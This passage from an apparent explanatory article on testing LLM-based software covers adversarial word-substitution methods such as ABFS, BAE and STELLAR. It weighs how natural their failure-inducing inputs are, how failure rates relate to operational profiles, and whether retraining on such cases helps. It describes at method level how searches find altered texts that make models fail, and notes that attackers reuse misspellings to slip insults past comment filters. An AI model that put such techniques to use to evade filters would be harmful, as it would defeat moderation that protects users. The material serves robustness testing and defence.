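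A limit on the change rate can have a similar effect. If the program may replace only one word, a mild synonym such as "climbed" for "rose" will rarely change the answer. A synonym for the wrong sense of the word, or a near-opposite, is more likely to change it. Three mild replacements might read better, but their change rate would be three times as high.

The problem is worse when the testing method and the measure use the same model. BAE, one of the four methods in the AEON study, uses BERT to suggest words for a gap in the text and picks one that makes the software fail. AEON then scores the result by the probability BERT assigns to each word. This gives BAE's replacements an advantage unrelated to how natural they seem to human readers. Huang and colleagues print one BAE result, a review that begins "My gone to work this weekend to do an oil change".

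ABFS doesn't use perplexity to guide its search, so it can't optimize for that measure directly. The lower perplexity of its test cases is therefore better evidence of naturalness than their low change rate, which the program limits by design. But ABFS still selects texts that make an LLM fail, and perplexity doesn't reflect some of the ways a text can read oddly.

The safest check is to have people rate the failures after the search has finished. The raters should see them mixed with unaltered messages from real users, without knowing which are which, and say whether a user could have written each one. Suppose they accept 90 of 100 real messages and 60 of 100 altered ones. The acceptance rate for altered messages is then 30 percentage points lower, give or take about 11. Huang and colleagues paid £300 for 6,000 answers. At that rate, three opinions on each of the 200 messages would cost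 £30.

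## What unnatural test cases are worth in practice

Reviewers reject many test cases, and reviewing the rejected ones takes time too. When Huang and colleagues had people judge 500 counted failures, only 15% were both natural and true to the original meaning. The 150 reviewers spent 15 to 25 minutes each, or about 50 hours in total, which is 40 minutes for every good case. Three people judged each case, so a single reviewer would need about 13 minutes per good case. These reviewers were paid survey participants who only answered questions. A developer who starts debugging a failure before noticing that the input makes no sense will lose more time.

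Some unnatural test cases might never reach the model in a finished product, because the product may correct spelling, strip unusual characters or refuse text in an unexpected language before it calls the LLM. Users may then be unable to cause a failure that was found by testing the model alone. The number of cases stopped this way depends on the product, and a tester can measure it by sending the cases through the complete software and counting how many reach the model unchanged.

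### How often a failure would happen in use

A valid failure proves that the software has a fault, but not how often users will run into it. That depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the software receives in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines the two in a formula for the failure rate. In simplified notation:

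$$p = \sum_x P_{op}(x)\, O(x)$$

P_op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and O(x) is 1 if the software fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. (If the answers vary from run to run, O(x) becomes the probability of a failure.)

Suppose the investment firm's classifier reads a million sentences a year. One fault affects only sentences with a certain stray symbol, which appears in one sentence in a million. Another makes the classifier misread "losses narrowed", which appears in one in 500. The first fault causes one error a year and the second causes 2,000, but a search that exposes each fault on one seed input counts one failure for each.

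Zhao's example is a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Zhao therefore separates debug testing, which looks for faults so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which checks whether the software is reliable enough for its intended use. ABFS is a debug testing method, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often users will see a failure. The failure rate a test measures also depends on how it searches for failures. *STELLAR*'s guided search produced about 2.5 times the failure rate of the other methods on the same software.

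A tester can still use a failure-seeking test to estimate the failure rate by correcting for how often the test uses each input. This is called importance sampling:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{op}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, O(x_i)$$

Here q(x) is the probability that the test picks x. Suppose half of the test requests for an in-car assistant contain slang, but only 5% of real requests do. If the assistant fails on 30% of slang requests and 10% of the others, the failure rate in the test is 20% and the corrected rate is 11%.

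The correction doesn't work for ABFS as published, because each text ABFS tries depends on the software's earlier answers, so nobody knows q. The correction would work for random combinations of features, like those STELLAR starts with, if the tester knew how often drivers use each combination.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates such frequencies from a usage log. The tester sorts the logged requests into kinds of similar difficulty and counts them. The estimate then comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model, a statistical method that gives a range for each kind's expected share:

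$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \;\le\; p_k \;\le\; \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

M is the number of logged requests, m_k is the number of those requests that are of kind k, and s sets how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2 and three garbled requests out of 50, the estimated share of garbled requests is 5.8% to 9.6%. With 300 out of 5,000, both limits are close to 6%. A kind that never appears among the 50 still has an upper limit of 3.8%, so a short log doesn't rule out odd inputs.

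Researchers often lack such logs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates operational profiles from benchmark data sets because real usage data was unavailable. Zhao cites its result that GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 80% of their questions from the easier set would get a correct answer about 84% of the time, compared with about 62% for a user with the opposite mix.

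Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of a prompt and saw the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differ by up to 76 percentage points. This shows that the model was extremely sensitive to format, but not how often users would write prompts in the formats that reduce accuracy.

### What realistic errors do to accuracy

Several recent studies imitate the mistakes people make instead of searching for the most damaging alteration. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) criticizes earlier work for using mostly adversarial or artificial noise, and mostly in English. It presents MulTypo, a program that generates typing errors to fit each language's keyboard layout.

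*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) simulated both typing and dictation. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions, and scored about 550,000 answers. The table gives some of the average changes in accuracy.

| Alteration | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Space left out | −0.9% |
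| Two adjacent letters swapped | −2.8% |
| Neighbouring key hit instead of the right one | −5.0% |
| Random letter instead of the right one | −5.9% |
| Fillers such as "um" added | −4.4% |
| Question rewritten as casual speech | −7.4% |
| Casual speech then shortened by an LLM | −24.1% |

These changes are relative, so a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly would get 57% right after a loss of 5%. The test in the last row imitates dictation software that tidies up a request before passing it on. A product's own handling of the input can therefore do more harm than the user's mistakes. But some of this loss is probably due to questions whose meaning changed. Among the questions that an LLM judge considered unchanged in meaning, the loss was 14.9%.

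The two rows on wrong letters weaken the complaint about unnatural test cases. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered performance by 3.1 percentage points on average, and a random letter lowered it by 3.6, so a tester who used random letters would have only slightly overestimated the harm from realistic slips.

Typing errors hardly mattered until about one word in eight contained one. When every word did, accuracy on maths problems fell by 30 to 40 points. Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B cope with random letters, which lowered its score on 164 maths problems by 7.3 points without reasoning but had no measurable effect with it. Reasoning helped less with casual speech, which lowered the score by 6.4 points without it and 5.5 with it. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning repairs errors that leave the original tokens in place, but this doesn't fit their finding that replacing letters destroys tokens.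 They also warn that their figures don't apply to the much stronger models in commercial products.

These losses look small next to ABFS's average success rate of about 64% on AG's News and StressTest's 13.5%, but the tasks, models and measures differ. Hu and colleagues report the net change in accuracy after each alteration, so answers that become correct offset new errors. The offsetting matters because 7.5% of answers changed between right and wrong when they ran the same unaltered question twice. ABFS, by contrast, counts a success if the model fails on any one of hundreds of versions of an input.

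Both kinds of result could be true of the same software. If each rewording independently had a 1% chance of causing an error, users would rarely notice. But a search that tried 265 rewordings, about as many as ABFS tries on a financial text, would find a failure for 93% of the seed inputs.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tests a program that grades students' answers. Replacing words with synonyms harmed its grading more than typing errors or simulated scanning errors, which are more realistic. But the program sometimes rejected an answer because a synonym had changed its meaning or broken its grammar. A developer who relied on the synonym test could therefore overestimate how badly the program handles ordinary variation.

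### Retraining on test cases

Developers can also add failed test cases, with the expected answers, to a model's training data. Early results conflict on whether this helps. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot and colleagues reported that training on 1,000 generated cases did not make a model more robust, although it then classified nearly all of those cases correctly. Jin and colleagues reported an improvement from training on cases generated with TextFooler. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues trained five models on each data set and found that robustness varied a lot between training runs. Jin and colleagues had trained only one model per training set, so their improvement may have been due to chance.

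Retraining can also lower accuracy on unaltered text. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that retraining made the same attack less successful but gradually reduced accuracy on unaltered IMDB film reviews. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), however, reports gains in both accuracy and robustness on AG's News.

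Retraining software may not help it handle real messages, even if the testing method then finds fewer failures. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) found that only models trained on natural errors could translate text with natural errors reasonably well. But *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports substantial gains from artificial errors of the right kind and amount. Insertions and deletions, which Belinkov and Bisk had left out, were essential. So artificial errors can help if they resemble real ones closely enough.

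Word substitution seems to fail this test for software that people deliberately try to fool. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on small changes of this kind did not improve robustness to human attackers. The researchers instead used a limited number of human attacks to generate similar ones. For hate speech detection, this raised the chance that the model ranks a hateful comment above a harmless one from 76% to 84% on current attacks. On a later round of attacks, it rose only from 77% to 79%.

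Removing bad test cases before retraining also helps. Huang and colleagues retrained BERT on film reviews, adding test cases equal to 5% to 25% of the training set. Adding a few randomly chosen cases improved both accuracy and robustness, but adding more made both worse. Cases with the best AEON scores gave better results at every size. They measured robustness by how often PWWS succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle users' messages.

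Training on realistic cases doesn't guarantee improvement either. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same correct answers to spoken-style questions as to written ones. Before training, it scored 60.9% on written questions and 57.2% on casual speech. The stronger of two basic training settings changed these scores to 58.0% and 58.3%, closing the gap mostly by making the model worse at written questions. Weaker training preserved most of the written score but didn't help with speech. Hu and colleagues conclude that light retraining can't remove the problem, which is a broad claim to base on a few settings and one model.

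### The case for odd inputs

Some real input is badly malformed. Scanners misread letters, speech recognition picks the wrong word, and people writing in a second language make unusual mistakes. Training that searches for a model's weak spots can miss such errors. G. Xu and colleagues (2021) point this out for scanned text in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*. Software that reads scanned contracts needs tests that imitate scanning errors, even if no person would write the resulting text.

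Errors also occur together. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that second-language English combined with typing errors lowered performance more than either did alone. On questions with a fixed answer, the combined loss was often smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. The combination is worth testing directly because testers can't work out its effect from separate tests.

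An input can look absurd in writing and still be realistic for a particular product. One of STELLAR's requests to BMW's assistant was "Schau me please a bar". The assistant mistook the language and replied in German that it had found nothing suitable. No driver would type this request, but speech recognition could produce it because "Schau" sounds like "show". The expert who reviewed the failures had seen a similar one when an English speaker pronounced German street names. He rated this type of failure highly severe, along with four of the other eight types.

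Attackers write unnatural text on purpose. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns attacks, from operational robustness, which concerns natural variation in use. An operational profile from last month's log predicts attacks poorly, because attackers change what they send when they discover what works. Someone who finds a spelling that gets insults past a comment filter can reuse it and tell others, so a very rare input can become common within days.

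An odd input may also expose a fault that ordinary inputs trigger. A tester can check by undoing the alterations one at a time and rerunning the software after each step. Suppose an input contains a stray symbol and three clumsy synonyms. If the software still fails when the only remaining change is "climbed" for "rose", the tester has found a natural test case. If the failure disappears when the symbol is removed, the symbol was necessary to trigger it, and the developer can decide whether users are likely to send it.

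### Counting usable failures

A tester can combine the two complaints in one measure, the number of valid, natural failures per 100 seed inputs:

$$\text{yield} = 100 \times \frac{N_{suc}}{N} \times r$$

N_suc/N is the success rate as a fraction, and r is the share of successes that reviewers judge both valid and natural. If each success costs c in queries and v to review, a usable failure costs c/r in queries alone and (c + v)/r including review. The numbers in this example are invented.

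| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 seed inputs | 90 | 60 |
| Share that pass review | 40% | 80% |
| Usable failures per 100 seed inputs | 36 | 48 |
| Query cost per success | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Query cost per usable failure | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| Query and review cost per usable failure, at $1 per review | $3.00 | $1.88 |

Method A has a higher success rate and cheaper queries, but method B produces more usable failures. Method B also costs less when the tester counts reviewers' time, because reviewers read fewer bad cases.

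The methods that Huang and colleagues tested would yield only about 6 usable failures per 100 seed inputs, because about 41 of every 100 test cases counted as failures and 15% of the reviewed failures were good. The true yield may be somewhat higher, since an alteration can change a text's meaning without changing the correct answer.

Xiao and colleagues don't report the share of successes that would pass review, so their results aren't enough to calculate ABFS's yield. For example, adaptive beam search's seven-point lead over ABFS would disappear if 50% of its successes passed review, compared with 56% of ABFS's.

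The tester can estimate r from a random sample. With 100 reviewed successes per method, the 12-point difference in yield between A and B would have a margin of error of about 10 points. This sample size is just large enough to tell the two methods apart, but detecting a smaller difference would require a larger sample.

Filtering test cases after the search saves review time but can't raise the yield, because it only removes cases. To raise the yield, the testing program has to filter during the search and keep searching when it rejects a case.

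### Which cases to keep

Developers rerun regression tests after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. They should keep only a few valid failures for each fault, because forty variants of the same failure would only slow the tests down. An odd input is fine if its correct answer is obvious, though a natural one is easier for the next developer to understand.

Estimating risk requires either a random sample from the usage log, including messages the software handles correctly, or a correction for how the test chose its inputs. If 1,000 independent, representative messages produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The failures ABFS finds can't be used to estimate this rate, however natural they are.

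For retraining, developers should keep only test cases that have correct labels and errors like those in the log. They should then test the new model on real messages, both clean and messy, that were not in the training data. If the original testing method succeeds less often after retraining, the model may only have learned to resist that method.

Security reviewers should keep the strange test cases, including those with stray symbols and deliberate misspellings, because attackers don't care whether their text reads well. They still have to remove false alarms. For example, a comment filter hasn't failed if it lets through an insult too mangled for readers to recognise.
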